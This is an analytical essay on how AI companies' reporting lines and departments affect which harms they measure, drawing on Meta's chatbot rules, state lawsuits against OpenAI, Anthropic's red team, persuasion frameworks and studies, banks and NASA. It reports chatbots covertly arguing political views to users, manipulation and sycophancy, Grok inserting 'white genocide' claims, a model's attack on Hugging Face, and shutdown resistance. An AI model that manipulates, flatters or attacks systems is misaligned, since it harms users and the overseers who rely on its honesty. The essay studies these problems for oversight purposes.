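Approval from several departments does not guarantee that anyone will stop an obvious harm. In August 2025, Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* revealed an internal Meta document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which set out what the company's chatbots could write on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules, according to Global News's version of the story.

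The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (Iowa Attorney General, 2025) adds that this applied to children as young as eight. The rules also allowed chatbots to produce false medical information and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

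Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It removed the passages about flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them, and called their inclusion an error, according to a letter from Senator Markey's office. Later that month, 44 state attorneys general warned Meta and eleven other AI companies to stop hurting children. Meta then stopped its chatbots from discussing self-harm and romance with teenagers, and limited teenagers to chatbot characters focused on education and creativity. A spokesperson admitted that the earlier guidelines had been inadequate and called the new steps "interim changes", according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025).

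Reuters did not report which department wrote the passages about children or whether anyone objected. Each department may have checked only the question in its own field. A lawyer could ask whether a law clearly prohibited such a conversation, an engineer could ask whether the chatbot would follow the rule, and both could approve the rule without deciding whether the conversation was good for a child. When many people approve a long document, each can also easily assume that someone else has read the worst page carefully.

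Meta's experience with social media may have contributed. Its policy staff had spent years deciding how much of other people's speech to allow, and they may have asked the same question about a chatbot, even though its words are the company's own. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, told Reuters that letting a user post troubling content is different from producing it.

The Decoder connects the rules with Meta's efforts to answer complaints about "woke AI", which included hiring a right-wing activist. Political complaints similarly influenced Facebook's misinformation detectors. Such pressure might help explain the passage about race, but it hardly explains the one about romantic conversations with children, because no political party was asking for that.

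### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

Lawsuits can draw a legal department's attention to harms that no frontier safety framework lists. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) accuses the company of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. The complaint mentions suicides, mass shootings, people losing critical thinking skills and children becoming addicted to ChatGPT, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The state argues that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to agree with users because longer conversations produce more data and more paying subscribers, the Miami Herald reports.

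Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that their complaints share large identical passages. The states allege that ChatGPT encourages delusions and gives bad medical and tax advice, and that OpenAI collects children's data without proper consent. Most of these harms are not among the four risks in OpenAI's legal framework.

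The penalties for separate harms could also add up. Arkansas wants $10,000 for each violation, and another $10,000 for each one that hurt an older or disabled person, according to *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026). At the lower rate, 100,000 violations would cost OpenAI $1 billion. The court would have to decide what counts as a violation, but a lawyer who expects a penalty for each one has a financial reason to find out how many users a problem affects, even if no single case is a disaster.

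The states' main legal argument is deception, which Zweifel-Keegan summarises in *A view from DC* as marketing ChatGPT as safe while speeding up safety testing. A company can reduce this legal risk by making its product safer or by making fewer promises about safety. It may also become more reluctant to record what it knows, as Meta's lawyers were about research on teenagers. The states are already using whistleblowers' warnings to argue that OpenAI should have known about the dangers.

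It's hard to tell which of OpenAI's safeguards came from the lawsuits. When several states began investigating the company, OpenAI pointed to protections it already had, including age prediction and tools for parents, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026). In August 2026, two months after Florida's lawsuit and two months before the other eight, it introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations.

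The teenage version came out in August, so the October lawsuits can't have caused it. Florida's lawsuit may have sped up its release, as may earlier pressure from private lawsuits and from attorneys general, who had written to OpenAI and other companies in August and December 2025. OpenAI's leaders may have wanted a safer product for teenagers anyway. Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the incidents in the states' complaints may have happened before the teenage version existed.

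A new safeguard may look good in court even if it works poorly in practice. Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for children, reported in October that some of the protections in the teenage version of ChatGPT didn't work as intended. It urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until the company had a safe product for teenagers. OpenAI says it has built protections for children and will keep improving them. A judge who accepted the existence of these features as proof of care, without asking how well they worked, would be doing what Edelman described.

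The states are also suing over OpenAI's research. In August, 15 states demanded that OpenAI be more open about its models' attack on Hugging Face, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Iowa's later complaint has a separate count about tests of autonomous agents. Arkansas wants the court to stop tests of OpenAI's most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that the safeguards work. California sued on November 16, and the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

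These claims could give lawyers a reason to examine experiments that they might once have left to researchers. But the claims came after the attack on Hugging Face had drawn attention to the danger, and lawsuits are better at making a company respond to a known harm than at helping it discover a new one.

### Anthropic's Frontier Red Team

Policy departments can do technical research as well as lobbying. According to *Inside the Anthropic 'Red Team' tasked with breaking its AI models* (Goldman, 2025), Anthropic's Frontier Red Team had about 15 researchers in September 2025 and was part of the policy division under co-founder Jack Clark. The team tested whether models could help with biological research or cyberattacks and how well they acted on their own, with a particular interest in national security. It was also responsible for publicising its findings. Most of the company's other safety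 teams, including Safeguards, were under its technical leaders.

On March 11, 2026, Anthropic combined the red team with two research teams that study the social and economic effects of AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026). Clark leads the new Anthropic Institute as head of public benefit, while Sarah Heck runs a separate public policy department. The red team therefore left the department that lobbies governments, but it still works under Clark and has much the same public role. Anthropic says the institute's goal is to tell the world what the company learns about the challenges of powerful AI.

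A team with this role has a reason to choose subjects that interest politicians and journalists. One of its researchers gave a talk at DEF CON, a large hacker convention, about Claude's success in hacking contests. The team's leader, Logan Graham, attended a congressional hearing in December 2025 (Graham 2025). Hacking and biological weapons suit these audiences because a short demonstration can show the danger, whereas it would be much harder to show on stage that a chatbot had slowly made someone more isolated.

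Jen Weedon, who researches red teaming at Columbia University, told Goldman that by placing the team where it did, Anthropic was treating catastrophic risks as political, reputational and regulatory problems as well as technical ones. She thought the placement probably gave Anthropic leverage in Washington. Clark called it "a very intentional decision" and said the team's evidence guides both the company and public debate. He also expected the team's work to lead eventually to a much larger market for AI, although he said safety was the main purpose.

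Some critics see a more selfish motive. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, has accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of using safety to scare lawmakers into passing rules that would hurt Anthropic's rivals. Amodei called this "an outrageous lie". The red team has published some reassuring results, which a team that wanted only to alarm people would avoid doing. For example, Anthropic reports on the team's blog that Claude fell behind the best human teams on the hardest challenges in one set of hacking contests.

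Working close to government may also have helped the team test nuclear risks, which OpenAI found difficult to study. In tests with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, the team found that Claude did not reveal sensitive nuclear information. Anthropic and the agency then developed a tool to flag dangerous conversations about nuclear technology. Policy staff already deal with officials, which could make such a partnership easier to arrange, but a research department could arrange one too. OpenAI has promised to consult national security officials about nuclear risks.

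The red team's choice of subjects may have had more to do with its staff and assignment than with its department. Graham called himself "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AI models will keep getting better, and said that people who join the team are probably more AGI-pilled than average. Researchers with that view would have reason to study models' future hacking abilities whichever department they worked in. Anthropic had also given work on self-harm and users' mental health to Safeguards, so the red team had less reason to take it up.

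The team's assessments led Anthropic to release Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with stricter protections against theft of the model and against help with chemical and nuclear weapons. This was a burden on the company, but it also gave Anthropic a chance to show that its model was powerful and that its safety process worked.

Outsiders can't easily check whether the team publishes a fair selection of its results. Clark said that models couldn't have learned the answers to some of Anthropic's hacking tests because the company had never published them. This makes the scores more trustworthy to the people who run the tests, but it prevents anyone else from repeating the tests.

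The institute's other teams also report to Clark and share the duty to inform the public. One of them, Societal Impacts, studies how people use AI in their lives, including subjects that have little to do with national security, so a public role doesn't have to limit researchers to weapons and hacking. Anthropic has published some unflattering results about everyday use, such as its figures on Claude's sycophancy.

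## What happened to persuasion as its owners changed?

Between 2023 and 2026, OpenAI reassigned responsibility for the risk that its models could change people's beliefs. It first gave the risk to the team that tested for catastrophic dangers, then left it to the company's behaviour rules, usage policy and misuse investigators. In May 2026 the risk reappeared, as "harmful manipulation", in a document that the legal department oversees. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had meanwhile added manipulation to its list of severe risks.

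### A tracked risk with four levels

In December 2023, persuasion was one of the four risks in OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework. Sam Altman had recently written that he expected "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", according to The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks*. OpenAI was concerned about the low cost of AI persuasion as well as the model's skill. Strong persuasion, such as a long personal conversation or a polished podcast, usually takes a lot of human work, but a model could produce anything up to its own skill level at almost no cost.

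OpenAI therefore graded each model by the level of human persuasion it could match. A "low" model was about as persuasive as a poor article, and a "critical" one could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interest. The Preparedness team had to run the tests and send a monthly report to the company's leaders, the board and the Safety Advisory Group. Possible tests included checking whether a model's writing increased donations to a charity, whether employees gave their passwords to a phishing site, and whether long conversations with a digital "friend" changed people's political beliefs. The scorecard also had a line for the share of users using OpenAI's models for political persuasion.

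In one of OpenAI's worked examples, the team rates a newly trained model "high" for persuasion, and the company holds it back until safeguards have reduced the risk to "medium". The company also tightens security in case foreign disinformation groups try to steal the model. But OpenAI left the scores blank in its sample tests and called its thresholds speculative, so an outsider couldn't tell what result would have been rated "high".

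### Why OpenAI removed it

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework and didn't make it a Research Category either. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company would instead handle the risk through the Model Spec, limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as influence operations. In this case, OpenAI moved the subject without moving or disbanding the Preparedness team.

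OpenAI argued that many of the problems with AI persuasion need solutions from society as a whole. It mentioned its work on C2PA, a standard for recording where content came from, and its support for state laws on the same subject. It also said that persuasion didn't fit the framework's criteria, pointing to the definition of severe harm. A manipulated election might not cause enough deaths or economic damage to meet that definition, or might cause them in ways nobody could trace back to a chatbot.

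Critics thought the timing of the change was odd. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn (2025) in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that it would be troubling if companies gave risks less priority just as AI systems were getting closer to posing them. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake for the same reason. Courtney Radsch, a Brookings fellow, said OpenAI was ignoring how dangerous persuasion could be for children and for people in authoritarian states.

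The blog thezvi challenged the idea that people could repair the damage later. If a model is persuasive enough, the people who would have to stop it may no longer want to. This is a good objection to leaving out "critical" persuasion, but it applies much less to a chatbot that wins a few more arguments than a person would.

Speaking anonymously to Goldman and Kahn, an AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI defended the decision. He said persuasion is hard to test before a release and more ambiguous than help with a biological weapon. Persuasion can also be used to talk someone out of a conspiracy theory, but few people have a good reason to want help with a pathogen.

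The new arrangement changed what a test could find. Under the Model Spec, staff can check whether ChatGPT refuses to manipulate someone's political views. This tests the model's behaviour but doesn't measure how many people a campaigner could persuade after getting around the refusal, so a model could become twice as persuasive and still pass. OpenAI said it would continue to study its models' persuasive abilities, but the framework no longer set a level of persuasiveness that would delay a launch.

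### Manipulation without tiers

When OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework for regulators in May 2026, the EU code of practice already listed harmful manipulation, and the company included it. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three risks in the document, but says it is still in the early stages of developing an approach to manipulation. It has no tiers for that risk and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing a model beforehand.

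OpenAI promises not to release a model if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level. The promise covers all four risks, so manipulation could in principle stop a release again. But the rule would be hard to invoke without a test or a tier to show that a model had gone too far. The Safety Advisory Group's recommendations inform the company's written case for accepting a risk, but OpenAI doesn't name a team that has to measure manipulation.

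OpenAI said the tiers were missing because the field was new, even though it had published four levels for persuasion in 2023. Those older levels were speculative, and persuasion is a broader subject than harmful manipulation. Still, the company had a rough scale and a team assigned to improve it, and less than three years later it described its approach as exploratory.

### Google DeepMind's decision

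Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. It was worried that someone could misuse models to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). The company set a critical capability level, the point at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A lower alert threshold warns staff that a model may soon reach that level.

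Two months later, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) reported that the model manipulated people more effectively than material made without generative AI, but not significantly more than earlier models did, and that it stayed below the alert threshold. The threat model separates process harms, in which a model bypasses someone's ability to reason, from outcome harms, such as losing money or damage to a democracy. Google's framework covers only outcome harms.

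In the method Google DeepMind (2026) describes, researchers record people's attitudes and then randomly assign them to material without AI, a model explicitly instructed to steer them, or a model without that instruction. Afterwards they measure people's attitudes again and observe their behavior. They look at whether a model succeeds in manipulating people (efficacy) and how readily it tries (propensity).

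The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), still includes manipulation. Google can publicly release a model that reaches the critical level only if safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. But it may consider what competitors have already released. If several companies' models were equally manipulative and had few safeguards, Google could decide that one more would add little risk. In April 2026, the company also introduced lower thresholds for significant but less extreme risks, but manipulation doesn't have one yet.

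Google DeepMind and OpenAI both call their work on manipulation exploratory. Google DeepMind still tested a model and published the result with that warning, so the early state of the research doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't do the same in its document for regulators. The teams' reporting lines may not explain it either, since Google's is unconfirmed. Google may also have been preparing for the EU code, which dates from the same year.

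### AI against expert persuaders

By 2026, researchers had good evidence that AI could out-argue trained persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of its four experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal, discussed it for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and been paid to prepare for about eight hours.

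The table lists some of the results next to OpenAI's old levels. The experiments used models from several companies, including OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.4.

| OpenAI's level in 2023 | As persuasive as | What the rating required | Closest result in the 2026 experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | A typical opinion article, or a conversation with a typical person | Nothing further before release | AI moved opinion 8.2 points more than ordinary people did |
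| High | A "country-wide change agent" | No release until safeguards reduced the risk to medium | No direct test; AI beat elite debaters by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9 |
| Critical | Someone who could get almost anyone to act against their own interest | No further development until safeguards reduced the risk to high | 48 percent of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI |

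On these figures, the models are clearly above the typical person in OpenAI's definition of "medium". Whether they count as "high" is a matter of judgement, because beating a debater in a private chat is not the same as shifting opinion across a country. The 2023 rules would have required someone at OpenAI to make that judgement before a launch.

The AI's advantage came from how much it wrote. It averaged 294 words a reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Factual claims seemed to account for much of the persuasion, whether or not they were true, and participants were bad at noticing false ones. A company could make a chatbot less persuasive by making it slower and briefer, but its product team would have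 little reason to agree to the change.

In the fourth experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, and professional canvassers raised them by about 7 pence. The experiment was similar to the donations test OpenAI sketched in 2023, although it used another company's model.

Among people who answered a second survey, usually about ten months later, the effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months.

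### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a chatbot tries to change people's political views without being asked. They built an assistant, let people get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary assistant, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

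Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for the policy by 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. The 1-point change is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, although a more sensitive attitude scale detected a small effect.

The assistant rarely had an opening to raise basic income. It did so in only about 3.4 percent of the covert group's conversations, and 40 percent of the group never encountered the argument, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics. People whose earlier chats offered more openings heard the argument more often but were no more persuaded, so frequency wasn't the whole explanation. A passing remark may be much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

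The difference between 1 and 21 also depends on timing. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, and results from Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that much of it would have faded within months. The covert instruction was deliberately mild, and a company that trained a model to persuade, instead of just instructing it, might have a larger effect.

A small effect can still matter if it reaches many people. If a chatbot had 100 million users and covert argument really raised support by 1 point, a million more of them would back the policy. Open conversations that raised support by 21 points would have to reach about 4.8 million users to gain as many supporters.

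### Which department would notice?

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) measured how persuasive seven models from four companies were in open conversation, using 19,145 participants, a control group and a survey. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, and Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. A research department could run this kind of test before a model's release, though the company would still have to decide how much persuasion is too much.

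Trust and safety staff might discover that a political campaign was using a chatbot to write to voters, and ban the account, without ever learning whether the messages changed anyone's mind. But their records can show how often people discuss politics with a chatbot. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that elections and voting made up about 0.51 percent of US conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026. Figures like this support OpenAI's preference for monitoring, because a persuasive model does little harm if hardly anyone has the kind of conversation in which it persuades.

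The covert effect would be easy for every department to miss. No user had broken a rule, so a reviewer would have had nothing to flag. A product team that tracked only usage would have seen no clear change, because the covert group sent about as many messages as the others. But in surveys, its members were slightly more likely to call the assistant biased and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A product team that asked such questions might have realised that something was wrong without knowing what it was.

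A company's staff may be in a poor position to object when the instruction comes from the company itself. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors ask a chatbot the same questions over time and check whether its answers become more political. Such audits would be needed to catch changes less obvious than the one in May 2025, when xAI's Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball.

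Researchers can measure how persuasive a conversation is, and the staff who monitor real use can measure how often such conversations happen. A company needs both measurements to estimate the total harm. OpenAI's 2023 scorecard had a place for both, and the Preparedness team was responsible for filling it in.

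## Does the reporting line cause the difference?

The reporting line probably has some effect on what a company measures, but nobody has isolated that effect at an AI company. The reporting line doesn't explain the published lists of severe risks well, because companies with quite different organisation charts list much the same risks. The best evidence that a safety department's position matters comes from banks and NASA.

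### What each explanation predicts

Which harms a company measures could also depend on its leaders' priorities, how easy each harm is to measure, the product it sells, the interests of the people who join each team, and the law. Any of these could produce the same pattern as the reporting line. If research teams test whether models help with pathogens while trust and safety teams count scams, the reason may be whom they report to, or it may be that people who worry about pathogens apply for research jobs. The explanations imply different results when one factor changes and the rest stay the same.

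| Explanation | What the company measures should change when | It should stay the same when |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | The safety team gets a new superior | A new chief executive leaves the reporting lines alone |
| Leaders' priorities | A new chief executive arrives, or the old one develops a new worry | The team moves but the same people run the company |
| Ease of measurement | Someone develops a cheap, reliable test | Leaders worry about a harm that nobody can test for |
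| Type of product | The company launches something new, such as a companion chatbot | The team moves but the product doesn't change |
| Staff interests | Specialists join or leave | The same specialists get a new superior |
| Law | A new law or lawsuit covers the harm | The team moves but its legal duties don't change |

Facebook's history fits two of these explanations. Mark Zuckerberg's interest in bias changed what the Responsible AI team worked on, but two departments under him still defined a fair misinformation detector in opposite ways. A chief executive's interest may determine which problem gets funded, while the department decides how to define and count it.

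### Similar lists at differently organised companies

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compares the safety frameworks of 12 companies as of December 2025 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Eleven of the frameworks cover biological weapons, ten cover cyberattacks and six cover AI that automates AI research. Only Google DeepMind's and NVIDIA's cover manipulation, and METR's summary doesn't show emotional dependence in any of them.

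Anthropic's Frontier Red Team was in the policy division at the time, OpenAI tested for dangerous capabilities within its safety organisation, and Microsoft had a central Office of Responsible AI. Despite these differences, all three companies listed biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research as severe risks. If the reporting line determined which severe risks a company lists, their lists should have differed more.

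The similarity has several likely causes. METR proposed this kind of document in 2023, and sixteen companies promised to publish one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Companies also borrow from each other, as OpenAI did from Meta, and staff move between them, as when former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Law is a weaker explanation for the original lists, because METR found most of these risks in companies' policies in August 2024, before the EU code and California's law existed. But the law may now make the lists harder to change. Under the EU code, companies should define risk tiers that are "measurable", which favours risks that already have good tests.

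A company's product seems to explain some of the exceptions. Cohere sells language models mainly to businesses, and its framework covers malware, insecure code, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination, any of which could get a business customer into trouble. But the product doesn't seem to explain Meta's framework, which covers only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, even though Meta made chatbots available to teenagers on some of the world's largest social networks.

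The lists now differ slightly more than they did. Anthropic's current policy has no specific threshold for cyberattacks, and OpenAI has added manipulation as a risk in the document it wrote for regulators.

Companies that list the same risks can also put very different amounts of effort into them. One might have 40 people working on the risk of biological weapons and two on cyberattacks, while another has the reverse. These documents are mostly about catastrophes, so they leave out everyday harms, where the safety team's department probably matters most. METR's comparison also covers only companies that published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* has listed six others, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that signed the Seoul commitments without publishing one.

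### Two changes at OpenAI

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, close to when it reorganised its safety work, so the case is weak evidence on whether the reporting line affects which risks a company tracks. OpenAI still had a Preparedness team at the time, which seems to count against the reporting line as the cause. But Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, reported that the head of Preparedness had left the post a few weeks earlier. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newsletter that the company had also restructured its safety organisation, putting all governance under the Safety Advisory Group and dividing preparedness work among several teams. The departing head had been "really closely involved" in preparing the new framework, so the change to the tracked risks may have begun under the old arrangement.

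That departing head was Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had earlier led Facebook's Responsible AI team, where he worked mainly on bias. When he took over Preparedness in July 2024, OpenAI had already chosen four catastrophic risks for the team to track, and bias wasn't one of them. This is only one career, and his interests may have changed between the two jobs, but at both companies the leaders seem to have had more influence than he did over what his team worked on.

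The sycophancy case is clearer. OpenAI still had no release test for sycophancy after its restructuring in early 2025, but it promised one soon after the GPT-4o update failed publicly that April. Difficulty measuring sycophancy can't explain the delay, because a test had existed since 2022. A change in leaders' priorities after the failure explains the timing better than the reporting line does.

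Deng and colleagues report that in early studies of responsible AI, developers at other companies who tested for fairness usually did so after a public incident or because one person pushed for it. Some had instructions to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" rather than look for bias. Studies published after 2023 more often describe regular procedures.

The same review covers four surveys that asked practitioners to compare concerns such as privacy, fairness and transparency. Privacy came first every time, which Deng and colleagues link to privacy laws. It's hard to see how the reporting line could produce the same result in all four. But laws don't guarantee good measurement. In finance, human resources and healthcare, where laws on privacy or discrimination already apply, companies often made fairness testing a formal requirement without giving anyone the support or expertise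 to do it.

### Banks' chief risk officers

Many banks have a chief risk officer, who watches for dangers across the whole business. The financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 tested all of these officers at once. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) used American banks' filings for 2006 to find out who the officer reported to, then compared the banks' share returns from July 2007 to December 2008.

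The researchers had this information for 85 banks, most of them fairly large. They compared banks whose risk officer reported to the board of directors or to the chief executive with banks that had neither arrangement, allowing for 14 other characteristics, such as size and capital. Returns were 24 percentage points higher where the officer reported to the board and 28 points lower where the officer reported to the chief executive. Return on equity, a measure of profit, showed the same pattern.

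These differences are too large for the reporting line alone to explain convincingly. The gap between the two groups is 52 points, twice the average bank's loss of 26 percent. Only seven banks had an officer who reported to the board and six had one who reported to the chief executive, so the estimates are very uncertain. The study's figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval of about 7 to 41 points for the board's advantage, and of almost zero to 55 points for the chief executive's disadvantage. Aebi and colleagues also acknowledge that they couldn't rule out other differences between the banks. For example, a cautious board might both insist on hearing from the risk officer directly and discourage risky lending.

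Other formal arrangements were less closely related to how well banks did. In a larger sample of 372 banks, those with a risk officer among their top executives did no better than the rest. In the smaller sample, banks with a risk committee had worse returns than banks without one unless the committee met more than about seven times a year, by the study's figures. The average was four meetings a year.

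Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, looked at the strength of risk management more broadly. They studied 72 large bank holding companies, which owned 78 percent of the American banking system's assets in 2007. They scored each company on whether it had a chief risk officer, that person's rank and pay, and how experienced and active the directors overseeing risk were. The score didn't include the reporting line.

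Ellul and Yerramilli measured a bank's risk by the average fall in its shares on the worst 5 percent of trading days each year. That fall averaged 4.7 percent overall. A score one standard deviation higher went with a fall of about 4.4 percent in the simplest comparison, and about 4.1 percent when the researchers compared each bank with itself in other years. Banks with high scores before the crisis also made more money and had fewer bad loans during it.

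Cautious leaders might both avoid risk and pay for a strong risk department, so the department could be a sign of caution and do little by itself. Some evidence supports this. Banks that did worst in the 1998 Russian financial crisis didn't strengthen their risk management more than other banks afterwards, which suggests that a bank's culture is hard to change. But a fixed culture can't explain why a given bank had smaller losses after its risk management score rose.

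Leaders who became more cautious over time could explain that, so Ellul and Yerramilli also predicted each bank's score from earlier changes at other banks of similar size, which its own leaders didn't control. They still found that higher scores went with smaller losses. They concluded that changes in leaders' attitudes couldn't explain the whole result, although they thought both explanations were partly right.

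The bank studies make it more plausible that an AI company's safety officer needs rank, pay and an active board to restrain a severe risk. They are much less useful for predicting which harms the officer will measure. Both studies measured bank performance by share prices and financial results, which bad loans eventually damage. But a chatbot that makes people dependent on it may increase its owner's profits for years, so a safety officer with all the authority of a bank's risk officer could still have no reason to look for dependence.

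### NASA's safety staff

The loss of the space shuttle Columbia gives more direct evidence about what an organisation records. Columbia broke up while returning to Earth in February 2003, killing seven astronauts, after a piece of foam hit its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

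NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for funding, and the programme's budget affected how much safety work it could "buy". One official at the Johnson Space Center held four roles across the centre, the programme and NASA headquarters, so he had to give an independent assessment of his own work.

Foam had hit shuttles many times before Columbia's last flight. But NASA's problem database included only the strikes that staff had declared "in-flight anomalies", which hid how often strikes happened. Prevalence figures for social media posts have the same weakness. During the flight, engineers asked for pictures of the possible damage to Columbia, and managers refused. The engineers therefore had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the best evidence.

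NASA had already tried to fix its reporting lines. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, an official inquiry recommended an independent safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's top administrator and have authority over safety across the agency. NASA created the office, but its head didn't get that authority, and safety staff elsewhere still depended on other programmes for money. Reviews in 1990 and 1999 again found that safety staff weren't independent enough. Reporting directly to the administrator achieved little because the safety office didn't control the funding for safety staff across the agency.

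The board that investigated the Columbia accident wanted NASA to pay for independent safety and engineering bodies from headquarters, not from the shuttle budget. These bodies would also decide which problems counted as anomalies, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A harsh critique of NASA's culture*, taking that decision away from people who had a launch schedule to meet.

The board didn't think a new organisation chart would be enough to solve NASA's problems, because an organisation's culture can "persist through reorganizations and the reassignment of key personnel". Spaceflight Now also quotes the board's warning that leaders' retirements, resignations and transfers couldn't solve those problems by themselves.

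The board was explaining a single disaster in hindsight, and it had no second shuttle programme for comparison. It did point to the Aerospace Corporation, an independent organisation that checks US Air Force rockets before launch. Those rockets failed 2.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial ones, but the two groups may have differed in many other ways.

NASA's experience is most relevant to an AI company that pays for safety staff out of a product's budget or lets product managers decide what counts as an incident. It is less relevant to harms that develop slowly. Everyone at NASA agreed that losing a shuttle would be a disaster, but people at an AI company may disagree about whether using a chatbot for five hours a day is harmful.

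### How to study a reorganisation

Existing research on AI companies can't separate these explanations. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, while three observed practitioners at work and only two ran controlled experiments. One researcher came closer to a before-and-after comparison by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners thought people were taking AI ethics more seriously, but such interviews don't show which harms their companies had started or stopped measuring.

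System cards could provide better evidence, because developers publish them with major releases. Researchers could draw up a fixed list of 20 harms, from biological weapons to emotional dependence. For each release, they would record whether the company reported a test for each harm and whether a bad result could block the launch. Two people should do this separately, ideally without knowing when the company reorganised.

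OpenAI's merger of its safety and research teams in July 2026 is an obvious case to study. Suppose its system cards covered 12 of the 20 harms in the year before the merger and 15 in the year after, while the average at companies that hadn't reorganised rose from 11 to 13. New laws, better tests and public scandals could have affected all the companies, so OpenAI's coverage might have risen by about two harms without the merger. The merger would then account for roughly one of the three additional harms.

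Which harms a team starts testing for would be more informative than how many. If the reporting line matters, a safety team under a research executive should add tests for cyberattacks or deception sooner than tests for loneliness. A chief executive who had become more worried about safety in general would have reason to add both. The researchers should publish their predictions before they look at the results, because almost any change can seem to fit a theory afterwards.

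The small number of AI companies makes it hard to rule out chance. If one company out of eight reorganises, there is a one in eight chance that its list of tracked risks will then change the most by luck alone. If this happened after two separate reorganisations, the chance would be one in 64. Companies also reorganise for reasons that may affect what they measure, and OpenAI's merger came at an especially turbulent time. A better case would be a team that gets a new superior for an unrelated reason, such as an executive falling ill.

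System cards don't include a company's private tests, so researchers would learn more if companies shared their launch checklists and records of staff time. A company worried about lawsuits could reveal which harms it measured each month without revealing the results.

Researchers could also test the effect of the reporting line with a simple experiment. They could give safety staff from several companies the same incident reports, randomly tell half that they report to the head of product and half that they report to the general counsel, and ask everyone to choose five harms to track. If 50 percent of one group and 70 percent of the other would choose emotional dependence, the experiment would need about 90 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. People might choose differently if their own promotion were at stake, so the experiment would probably underestimate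 the effect of a real superior.

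## Which arrangements make neglected harms visible?

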